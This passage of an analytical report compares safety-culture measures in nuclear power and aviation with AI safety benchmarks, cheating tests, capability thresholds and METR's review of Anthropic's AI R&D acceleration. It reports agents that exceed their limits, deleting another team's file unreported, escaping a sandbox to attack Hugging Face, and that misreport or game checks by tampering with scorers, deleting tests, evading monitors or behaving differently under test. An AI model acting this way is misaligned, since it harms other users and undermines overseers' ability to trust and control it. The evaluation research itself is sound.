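| Performance measure | Correlation with overall culture score, 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Allegations that staff took to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings with a culture-related tag | −0.39* | −0.20 |
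| Those tagged as human performance | −0.28* | −0.12 |
| Those tagged as finding and fixing problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Formal issues the NRC had opened | −0.23 | −0.26* |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Human error rate | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Workplace accident rate | 0.01 | −0.25 |

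*Statistically significant at the 5% level.

Thirteen of the 22 correlations are significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one. They are modest. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation between sites that the two measures have in common, and here it ranges from 7% to about 20%. With only 63 sites, the individual figures are also imprecise. The correlation of −0.37 for shutdowns is compatible with a true value between about −0.13 and −0.57, so the differences between the two years may mean little.

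A statistical model with all nine factors accounted for between 23% and 52% of the variation in most of the 2010 measures. Nine factors can fit 63 sites fairly well by chance, and the standard adjustment for this lowers the share for allegations from 52% to 43% and the share for human error from 30% to 18%. For 2011, the model was statistically significant for only two of the 11 measures, allegations and chemical impurities.

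The workplace accident rate was the only measure with no significant link to the overall score in either year. Serious injuries were rare at these plants, and the Baker panel warned after Texas City that injury figures are a poor guide to the risk of a major accident, though companies commonly use accident rates to judge safety. The factor covering personal responsibility, one of the nine, also performed badly. Its statements, such as having a duty to raise concerns, scored an average of 6.54 out of 7. Almost everyone agrees with flattering statements about themselves, so the answers hardly distinguish one site from another.

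Morrow and colleagues say their study cannot show that culture causes good performance. Staff who have just lived through several emergency shutdowns may rate their managers lower. This could explain some of the link in the 2010 figures, which cover the whole year, including months before anyone answered the questionnaire. The 2011 figures avoid that problem, but a plant that ran badly in 2010 was probably still running badly in 2011, and the researchers did not adjust for its earlier performance. A third factor, such as an owner with enough money for both maintenance and training, could also improve both morale and equipment.

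Some of the outcomes are also close to measures of culture. When inspectors tag a finding as a failure to identify problems, they judge much the same thing that the questionnaire measures. Allegations overlap with it too, since staff may go to the NRC because they distrust their plant's own reporting system. Shutdowns and chemical impurities are more independent, and they are two of the three measures that were significantly linked to culture scores in both years. The study did not compare culture scores with any plant's calculated core damage frequency, so it does not show whether plants with better cultures come closer to the safety goals. It also did not set a score that counts as healthy, since no established threshold exists.

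Studies of other industries found links of similar strength. Morrow and colleagues summarise three meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier research and adjust them upwards to allow for imprecise measurement. Beus and colleagues (2010) found a correlation of −0.24 between an organisation's safety climate and its injury rate across 11 studies, and Christian and colleagues (2009) found −0.39 across six. Clarke (2006) found a weaker link in 25 studies that looked back at past accidents (0.22, ignoring the sign) than in six that measured climate first and accidents afterwards (0.35). If poor climate scores were merely a reaction to accidents, one would expect the opposite, though six studies are not many.

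The meta-analyses found much stronger links, from 0.43 to 0.61, between climate and how safely employees said they behaved. However, the same people usually answered both sets of questions, and those who wanted to make a good impression would answer both favorably. A more informative five-year study by Neal and Griffin found that climate influenced staff's motivation, which influenced how safely they worked, and that unsafe work predicted more accidents the following year. Climate scores by themselves did not predict those accidents. On this evidence, a good climate score is mildly encouraging, but small differences in score are a poor basis for ranking companies.

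### The Boeing panel

The FAA delegates part of its certification work to manufacturers. More than 1,000 Boeing employees approve designs, witness tests and inspect parts on the FAA's behalf, although Boeing pays them and controls their careers. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, and in 2020 Congress ordered an independent review. The FAA published the review panel's findings in February 2024 as *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

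Congress asked the panel whether Boeing's safety processes fostered the kind of culture that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, describes in its safety manual. The panel also had to judge how well Boeing had instilled "a commitment to safety above all other priorities" in the staff who support its work for the FAA, and whether the company could make reasonable decisions in that role. The panel used the same model of a good culture that Boeing had adopted, which consists of Reason's four parts plus a fifth, an "informed culture".

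The panel, whose members included specialists from NASA and the FAA, worked for about a year in three teams. One team analysed more than 100 policies and procedures from the more than 4,000 pages Boeing supplied. Another studied seven surveys that Boeing and two of its unions had conducted, and sorted the responses into positive and negative. The third developed questions for more than 250 interviews, each at least an hour long, with FAA staff and with Boeing employees from line workers to a board member.

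Boeing had taken many formal steps on safety. In 2019 it opened a confidential reporting portal, Speak Up, and set up a permanent board safety committee. In 2020 the FAA accepted the commercial aircraft division's safety management system. By 2022 Boeing had a chief aerospace safety officer, mandatory safety training and an ombudsperson for the employees who act for the FAA. The panel agreed that the safety management system's procedures reflected the ICAO and FAA frameworks.

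Interviews and union surveys gave different results, and the panel described a "disconnect" on safety culture between senior management and everyone else. Boeing's rules named Speak Up as a preferred way to report, but employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. The panel could not verify that anyone tracked these reports to managers and resolved them systematically. Managers who decided on pay and promotion could also end up investigating reports from their own teams, so some employees hesitated to report. Those who did report were not consistently told the outcome.

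Boeing had also restructured the management of the employees who act for the FAA, to protect them from pressure. The panel thought the new structure was better, but some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Retaliation was still possible through salaries and furlough rankings. The panel asked Boeing for measurements of whether such changes had worked and received none. Boeing counted how many people had completed its safety training but did not measure whether they had learned from it.

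Some of the problems were at the regulator, the FAA, so a review of Boeing's culture alone would have missed them. FAA staff described cases in which their managers overruled the agency's oversight team by reaching agreements with Boeing without consulting the team.

### What the documents would have shown

An assessor who used a checklist and interviewed no one would probably have rated Boeing highly. The company had a policy, a reporting channel, training, board oversight and a structure that matched international standards. Anyone who scores AI companies on their published safety frameworks has roughly the same kind of evidence.

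A careful reader could have noticed problems in Boeing's safety documents. The FAA panel found the documents complicated and constantly changing. The only explanation given for one revision of the main safety manual was "Major Rewrite". Written procedures still described the old organisational structure. Boeing had detailed instructions for assessing the safety of product decisions but none for identifying which business decisions affect safety. Its public shareholder documents showed that product safety accounted for about 4% of the annual bonus award for 2022. That figure is better evidence of Boeing's priorities than a policy statement, although it leaves out other ways in which safety could affect executives' pay.

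These documents contained no evidence that staff distrusted Speak Up or that engineers still took instructions from their former supervisors. Someone had to ask the employees to find this out.

The panel's method had weaknesses. It developed its criteria for evaluating the interviews only after conducting them, and serious quality problems at Boeing became public while it was working, so hindsight could have influenced the criteria. It often reports results as "many" or "a majority" without giving figures. Outsiders cannot check the published findings because confidentiality agreements kept Boeing's proprietary material out of them. Some interviewees said that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which could have made them more guarded. The panel also counted it against Boeing that many employees were unfamiliar with terms such as "just culture", but a mechanic who has never heard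 the term may still be able to report mistakes without fear.

Some of these weaknesses limit comparisons more than they limit the panel's ability to identify problems at Boeing. Staff at several levels and sites described similar problems, and the panel could check some of them against Boeing's written procedures. But it examined no other manufacturer, so its findings cannot show whether Boeing's culture was worse than that of Airbus. It also did not repeat an earlier assessment in a way that would measure change. The panel acknowledged that its methods were mainly qualitative and recommended that Boeing conduct periodic assessments with help from outside specialists.

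None of the panel's 27 findings refers to the target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To conclude that fear of retaliation is bad for safety, the panel needed to know only that crashes are bad and that engineers who stay silent make them more likely. Congress did supply a criterion, that safety come above all other priorities, but it was less helpful. The National Academies observe that an airline can be completely safe only if it never flies, and the panel itself noted that regulators might find such phrases hard to enforce. In August 2023, during the review, Boeing changed its policy from "we make safety our top priority" to "safety is our foundation". It is hard to say what evidence would show that a company had met one of these standards and not the other.

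The panel made 53 recommendations and gave Boeing six months to produce a plan for acting on them. The head of the FAA cut this to 90 days, according to an April 2024 statement from the Office of Senator Cantwell. In September 2024, FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) announced that the agency agreed with all 53 and was tracking the completion of each one. Completion is another proxy for safety culture, because Boeing can explain the anonymity of Speak Up more clearly, as the panel recommended, and its employees may still not believe that the system is anonymous. Repeating the interviews would be a better test, especially if the panel's successors wrote down beforehand which answers would count as improvement.

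## Safety tests for AI systems in use today

AI has no counterpart to aviation's target for catastrophic failures, but testers already publish safety scores for models in use today. These scores could serve as safety criteria if testers agreed on what counts as a failure and how many failures to tolerate. They are also a tempting proxy for safety culture, since a company that cares about safety should produce safer models. Some indexes that grade AI companies, including the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, already use test results.

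### What "safe" can mean for one chatbot

Einarsson and colleagues list several meanings of "safe", drawing on a January 2023 workshop held by a Northwestern University research centre. People may call an AI system safe because it causes no harm, does more good than harm, or causes less harm than the system it replaces. Some would even call it safe because it could do less harm than that system in the future.

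Suppose a health insurer replaces its nurses' phone line with a chatbot (the figures are invented). In their last year, the nurses took 100,000 calls and gave advice that harmed 50 callers. The chatbot is free and never closes, so in its first year it has 400,000 conversations. Its advice harms 120 people but persuades 2,000 others to go to hospital in time for treatment they would otherwise have missed.

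If "safe" means causing no harm, a definition ISO/IEC reject, the chatbot is unsafe and so were the nurses. If it means doing more good than harm, the chatbot is probably safe, though an assessor who learned that 30 of the 120 people had died would want to know how ill the other 2,000 were.

The chatbot harms 3 people per 10,000 conversations, compared with 5 per 10,000 calls to the nurses' phone line, but it harms more people in total. The total matters to Einarsson and colleagues, whose workshop considered the scale of a system as important as the harm to each person. It is also unclear what people in the 300,000 extra conversations would have done without the chatbot. Some might have searched the web, and others might have had no advice.

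Finally, the developers may expect next year's version to harm only 40 people, fewer than the nurses did. If the potential to become safer than the nurses is enough, today's chatbot already counts as safe, and almost any developer could claim the same potential for almost any product.

### From a reading to a number

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a rule for grading the responses. To test the chatbot, doctors might write 200 descriptions of symptoms that call for an ambulance. The rule might be that a response fails if it does not advise calling one. The testers give the chatbot each description, and a doctor or a second AI model grades the responses. If six responses fail, the chatbot's failure rate is 3%.

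This rate counts harmful mistakes but not benefits. To compare the chatbot with the phone line, the testers would have to give nurses the same descriptions. The rule would also give a perfect score to a chatbot that recommended an ambulance for every headache.

The published benchmark R-Judge has a similar weakness. In it, a model labels 571 records of what AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by using software tools) did as safe or unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time, which gives it a score of 2 × 0.527 × 1 ÷ (0.527 + 1), or 0.69. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that five of 21 models scored lower than this, although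 all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The program would have scored only 0.5 if the benchmark had averaged accuracy on unsafe records with accuracy on safe ones.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen ability tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then gave each model a single capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores that varies most between models. The capability score captured about 71% of the variation between models.

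Next, they measured the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark, after adjusting the safety scores so that higher always means safer. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
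| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally when making decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to bypass its safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful behaviour in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
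| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated with general ability at least as strongly as ordinary ability tests did with one another (0.68 on average). Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track capability. They call it safetywashing when someone presents a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

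The scoring rule alone can determine which half a benchmark falls into. Calibration, for example, is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One common measure of it, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. Another measure, which leaves out a term that depends on accuracy, had a correlation of only 0.20.

A test that correlates highly with capability can still be a useful safety criterion. If a better-informed chatbot recommends fewer wrong doses, its users are safer, whatever caused the improvement. But such a test is a poor proxy for safety culture. ETHICS scores also had a correlation of 0.82 with the amount of computing used to train the models, so a company could raise its score by buying more computing power, without giving safety higher priority. Tests on which more capable models do no better, or do worse, are more promising for measuring safety culture,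 because a company probably has to work on safety to do well on them.

Later work by Wang and colleagues complicates the 2024 result. They tested models from 2024 and 2025 and found that the link with capability depended on which part of a score they examined. On R-Judge, accuracy averaged over unsafe and harmless records correlated at 0.71 with a test of general knowledge, but accuracy on harmless records alone correlated at only 0.16. The correlation for harmless records had been 0.85 when they had tested only nine models, so results from small sets of models can be misleading.

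They also found that three agent-safety benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least capable models, ranked safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Yet it recognised only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless. AgentHarm's score does not distinguish refusing a task from failing at it, so a model can appear safe because it is incompetent.

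Work aimed specifically at safety seems to help. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on how agents fail, reports that improvements in capability and safety are only partly correlated. Safety training made agents much less vulnerable than greater capability alone would predict.

### Gray Swan's cheating test

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker publishes results from 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. That benchmark covers 20 models, and a model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

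*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes three kinds of cheating. An agent may tamper with the program that scores it, reach its goal in a way that undermines the goal, or cross a boundary it should have respected. In one example, an agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

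OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%. Four models whose weights anyone can download cheated in between 16.6% and 44.1% of runs, and xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%.

These rates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the test clearly separates the best models from the worst but probably not models with similar scores. An average can also hide where the cheating happens. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated in 4% of runs of every scenario. A customer whose work resembled that one scenario would see the first model cheat far more often than the second.

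The test does not score companies. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, so Google is far ahead of xAI if judged by Neon but behind if judged by Flash. An assessor could reasonably judge a company by its newest model, its most popular or its worst. The newest model is the best guide to what the company does now, whereas the most popular one affects the most people. A company's standing also depends on which harm is tested. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the strongest on another of Gray Swan's benchmarks, which tests whether agents resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

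Testers also define and detect cheating in different ways. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts an agent as cheating when it leaves the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Under that definition, deleting another team's file might not count if no rule forbade it. The institute uses an AI monitor to read what each agent did, and treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. NIST, the American standards agency, likewise warns that its figures show what its own tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) tries to avoid the problem by planting opportunities to cheat and using a program to detect when an agent takes them. This makes detection reliable, but only for cheating that uses the planted opportunities.

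Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the scenarios. The company pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it sells private tests to AI developers. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports wider doubts about the independence of outside evaluators and the state of their science.

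### Average and consistent performance

A model can have a low average failure rate and still not give the right answer every time someone asks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) studies this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. The researchers, who work at Google, asked each of 18 models every question six times. They calculated how often a model is right on a single try, and how often it would be right on all 16 tries if it answered each question in a family four times.

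The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but on average they got all 16 answers right in only 85.8% of families. Small differences between models also grew when all 16 answers had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on whole families.

About half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes. Testers can find a consistent mistake by asking once, provided they ask the right question. In one family of four variants, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same one. The models gave 78 wrong answers in 108 tries on that variant, and 11 on the other three combined. A tester who used only one of those three would have missed most of the problem.

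These are not safety questions, and the researchers kept only those that at least one model had already failed, so failures are probably more common here than in everyday use. But the same arithmetic applies to the medical chatbot, whose users will describe a heart attack in thousands of different ways.

### How many clean runs are enough

Dangerous advice should be much rarer than a miscounted mug, which makes it harder to measure. Suppose the chatbot gives such advice with probability p in each conversation. The chance of seeing none in n independent test conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, testers need this chance to be no more than 5%. Setting it equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives:

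n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 conversations without a failure, testers can say only that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 conversations without a failure, or about 47,000 conversations if they see a single failure. Even at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a chatbot with 400,000 conversations a year would give dangerous advice about 40 times a year.

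Current benchmarks are far smaller. Most of the models that Kelly and colleagues tested solved at least one question in all 136 families, but the 95% interval for this score extends down to 97.3%. The 3/n rule gives a similar figure of 97.8%. Gray Swan's 25 scenarios, run five times each, would give 125 runs. A model that never cheated in 125 independent runs could still have a true cheating rate of 2.4%.

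Runs of the same scenario are not fully independent, and more repeats cannot fix this. After 30,000 runs of 25 scenarios, testers would know a lot about those scenarios but little about others. The test conversations also have to resemble the ones people will really have, which nobody can predict exactly for a new product. Testers cannot calculate the failure rate from components, as aircraft manufacturers do, because a language model does not divide into parts with known failure rates.

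The rule also assumes that failures occur at random, but attackers look for them. In a public competition that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 0.3% of attempts to break the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, succeeded. At that rate, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Whether 0.3% is tolerable therefore depends on how many attempts the company allows and what a successful attacker could do.

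### When a model recognises the test

Any estimate from a test rests on the assumption that the model behaves the same way in use. Manheim's example of car makers who cheated on emissions tests shows how this assumption can fail. If a model can tell that it is in a test, it may behave better there than it does with customers, and 30,000 clean runs would then show only how it behaves in tests. A model could also behave worse in tests, if it treats an artificial scenario as a game and breaks rules it would follow in real work.

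Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, among three limits of testing a finished model. It is unclear how much this ability distorts scores. Seikouri's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent* describes an OpenAI experiment in which changing the stated objective moved a model's score by up to 74 percentage points. This account is second-hand, and a model that reacts to what it is told about a test may not be able to recognise one unaided. If models can recognise tests unaided, the effect on their scores could be large.

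Researchers can partly avoid the problem by studying real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions in which agents wrote software for actual users. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in a similar share. One agent deleted a test it could not convert, then reported that it had converted the set. But these rates are harder to compare between companies, because customers give different agents different tasks.

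The other two limits that Apollo Research lists concern the company more than the model. Some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to worrying behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Four months later, OpenAI released the model with the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. That score may reflect real improvement, but an assessor of OpenAI's safety culture would also need to know who was supervising the agents in July and what the company changed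 afterwards.

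## Thresholds for AI systems not yet built

Gray Swan could count how often GPT-6.2 Astra cheats, but nobody can run that test on a model that a company plans to train next year. Today's models are an uncertain guide to future ones. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* analyses how far one new model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, jumped ahead of the earlier trend. Engineers also cannot calculate a future model's failure rate from its components, the way they can for a planned reactor.

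Companies therefore state in advance, in a published safety framework, what they will do if a model turns out to have dangerous abilities. The framework explains how the company identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its most advanced AI. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company intends to strengthen its safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. By December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published frameworks and nine of them used capability thresholds.

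Governments have begun to expect thresholds too. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe how they define and assess theirs. The European Union's code of practice asks signatories to define measurable tiers for each severe risk. These have to include at least one tier that the model has not reached, so signatories must describe a danger before they have built anything that poses it.

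### From tolerance to control

A threshold makes most sense as one step in a sequence that starts with a company's risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, and ends with what the company does if its safeguards are not ready. Suppose a company worries that its next model could help criminals black out a city. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Link | Invented example | What published frameworks usually contain |
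|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | At most 1 chance in 1,000 per year that criminals use the model to black out a city for a day | Words such as "acceptable", without a probability |
| Scenario of harm | 20 unskilled groups a year use the model to try to break into a grid operator's network | A description of the danger, without the number of attackers or their chances |
| Key risk indicator (a measurable proxy for the size of the risk) | How many of 50 simulated break-ins the model completes | Plans for tests, often without a score that counts as dangerous |
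| Threshold | 10 of the 50 | A description in words of what the model can do |
| Key control indicator (a measurable proxy for how well a safeguard works) | The share of groups that the safeguards stop | A promise of adequate safeguards, without a target |
| If the control is not ready | No release | Usually present |

The tolerance determines the threshold. If 20 groups together may succeed no more than once in 1,000 years, each group's annual chance of success must stay below 1 in 20,000. The company's security experts judge that a group would reach this chance with a model that completes 10 of the 50 simulated break-ins, so they set the threshold there.

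The finished model completes 30. The experts now put each group's chance of causing a blackout at 1 in 200, which would mean a blackout about once every ten years. That is 100 times the tolerated rate, so the safeguards have to stop 99% of groups. The company hires 300 teams to try to get past the safeguards, and 12 succeed, so the safeguards stop only 96% of teams. The remaining risk is about 1 in 250 per year, four times the tolerated rate, and the company postpones the release.

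The teams in this test may rephrase a refused request as often as they like, as real criminals would, so counting refused requests instead of defeated teams would make the company's safeguards look much better than they are. The chain also depends heavily on the experts' judgement that 10 simulated break-ins correspond to a 1 in 20,000 chance of a real blackout. If they are wrong by a factor of ten, the company will have set the wrong threshold, however carefully it runs the tests.

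Real companies rarely risk that kind of error, because they leave out the numbers. A stated probability of harm is not among the nine elements that METR lists as common to frameworks. In the versions METR compared, Anthropic intended its safeguards to reduce risk "to acceptable levels" and OpenAI required developers to "sufficiently minimize" it. Without a risk tolerance, a company cannot work out how good its safeguards need to be, and two assessors who agree on every test result could still disagree about whether the model is safe to release.

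Microsoft argues that thresholds stated in words offer flexibility while methods for assessing these risks are still immature. xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, rely much more on benchmark scores. A score is easier to check, but if the company hasn't connected it to a scenario of harm, it could be as arbitrary as the 100 catastrophic failures that regulators once assumed for every aircraft. Flexibility, however, lets managers decide what counts as dangerous after they have seen the results. Error budgets for internet services work because managers give up that freedom beforehand.

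Companies include the last link most often. Nine of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting a release and eight had conditions for halting development. But a promise to stop if the safeguards are inadequate is weak unless the company clearly defines "inadequate".

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Several companies have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The worry is that AI systems will improve faster than people can understand or control them. This threshold is a useful test case because Anthropic has set a number for it, outsiders have tried to measure it, and Anthropic has announced that the threshold was met.

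Anthropic has reworded the threshold several times. In March 2025 it split an earlier version into two levels, the ability to fully automate entry-level research work and the ability to cause a "dramatic acceleration" in progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the current wording, which Anthropic can meet in two ways. The first is a company-wide doubling in the pace of progress, defined as making "as much progress in one year" as the baseline rate would produce in two. AI's contribution to research must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must be likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The second is having a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

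The company warns that doubling progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagree. In informal polls that October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But a researcher who can set up ten experiments in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for a training run, and all ten may fail. Lines of code and staff's impressions are therefore poor measures of the pace of progress.

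### How METR measured the speed-up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure that pace directly. Over 11 weeks, METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work.

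Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. From one model to the next, this score rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty varies give estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its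 models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

Including unreleased models made a lasting change in the pace of AI progress look more likely than a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and had otherwise kept its old pace. METR could place internal models on the same timeline, dating each one by when most Anthropic employees gained access to it.

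The threshold also depends on the cause of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Its subjective guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. One of the researchers METR interviewed thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus.

Even an exact measurement of the speed-up might not settle whether Anthropic had met its threshold, because the answer depends on the baseline. METR compared the current pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's policy compares it with the pace the company would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Suppose the pace has exactly doubled since METR's earlier period, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would have risen to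 1.2 times the old rate, so the current pace is only about 1.7 times what it would have been. METR also acknowledged that Anthropic may have been unusually slow before late 2025. In that case, the current pace might be less than double its fastest earlier progress.

### What Anthropic told the public

Under its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic publishes partly redacted risk reports and aims to have independent outsiders review them. The public version of its August 2026 report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". The private version, which METR could read, was less reassuring because it gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true overall figure could plausibly exceed two.

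METR calculated that one of the report's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. "Less than two" was accurate, but few readers would have guessed that the figure was so close to two. METR thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative and that the public report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

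Anthropic then changed its position in the documents for its stock market listing. The version of 26 October warned investors that the company might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November Anthropic added that this had already occurred. On 9 November it judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold. The reasons it gave were its overall pace of progress and "what we expect from future models", not anything it had seen current models do.

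The policy allows for this, since the threshold applies if Anthropic either observes a doubling or expects one. Including expectations makes sense because much of the evidence is, according to Anthropic's filing, "derived from lagging indicators". A benchmark can show faster progress only after researchers have done the work, so a company that waited for the benchmarks would strengthen its safeguards too late. HSE asks chemical plants to track leading indicators for much the same reason.

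### Could an outsider have checked?

Outsiders could check parts of the claim that progress had sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But outsiders cannot tell from public scores how much of Anthropic's progress came from AI doing the research, which is what the threshold is about.

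METR could examine that question but its readers could not, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and, METR reports, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said these details could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

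The announcement of 10 November is even harder to check because it rests on forecasts. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. METR had seen forecasts of a future model's results but could not publish them. Outsiders can confirm that Anthropic made the announcement and that its policy permits one based on expectation, but they cannot confirm that the expectation was reasonable. If Anthropic published the pace it expected by a given date, METR or another evaluator could at least check the forecast afterwards.

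Anthropic had relied on private evidence before. It attributed the jump in Claude Mythos Preview to human research after interviewing the people involved. It called those interviews its most direct evidence and the part it was "least able to substantiate publicly". *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR (2026) reviewed that report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the support was a staff survey, which METR thought revealed little about the overall risk because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

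Public checking of Anthropic's threshold conflicts with commercial secrecy because the evidence for the threshold is about how to make AI research faster. The more convincing that evidence is, the more useful it may be to competitors. A nuclear regulator does not face this conflict, since it can publish a limit on core damage without helping anyone build a reactor faster.

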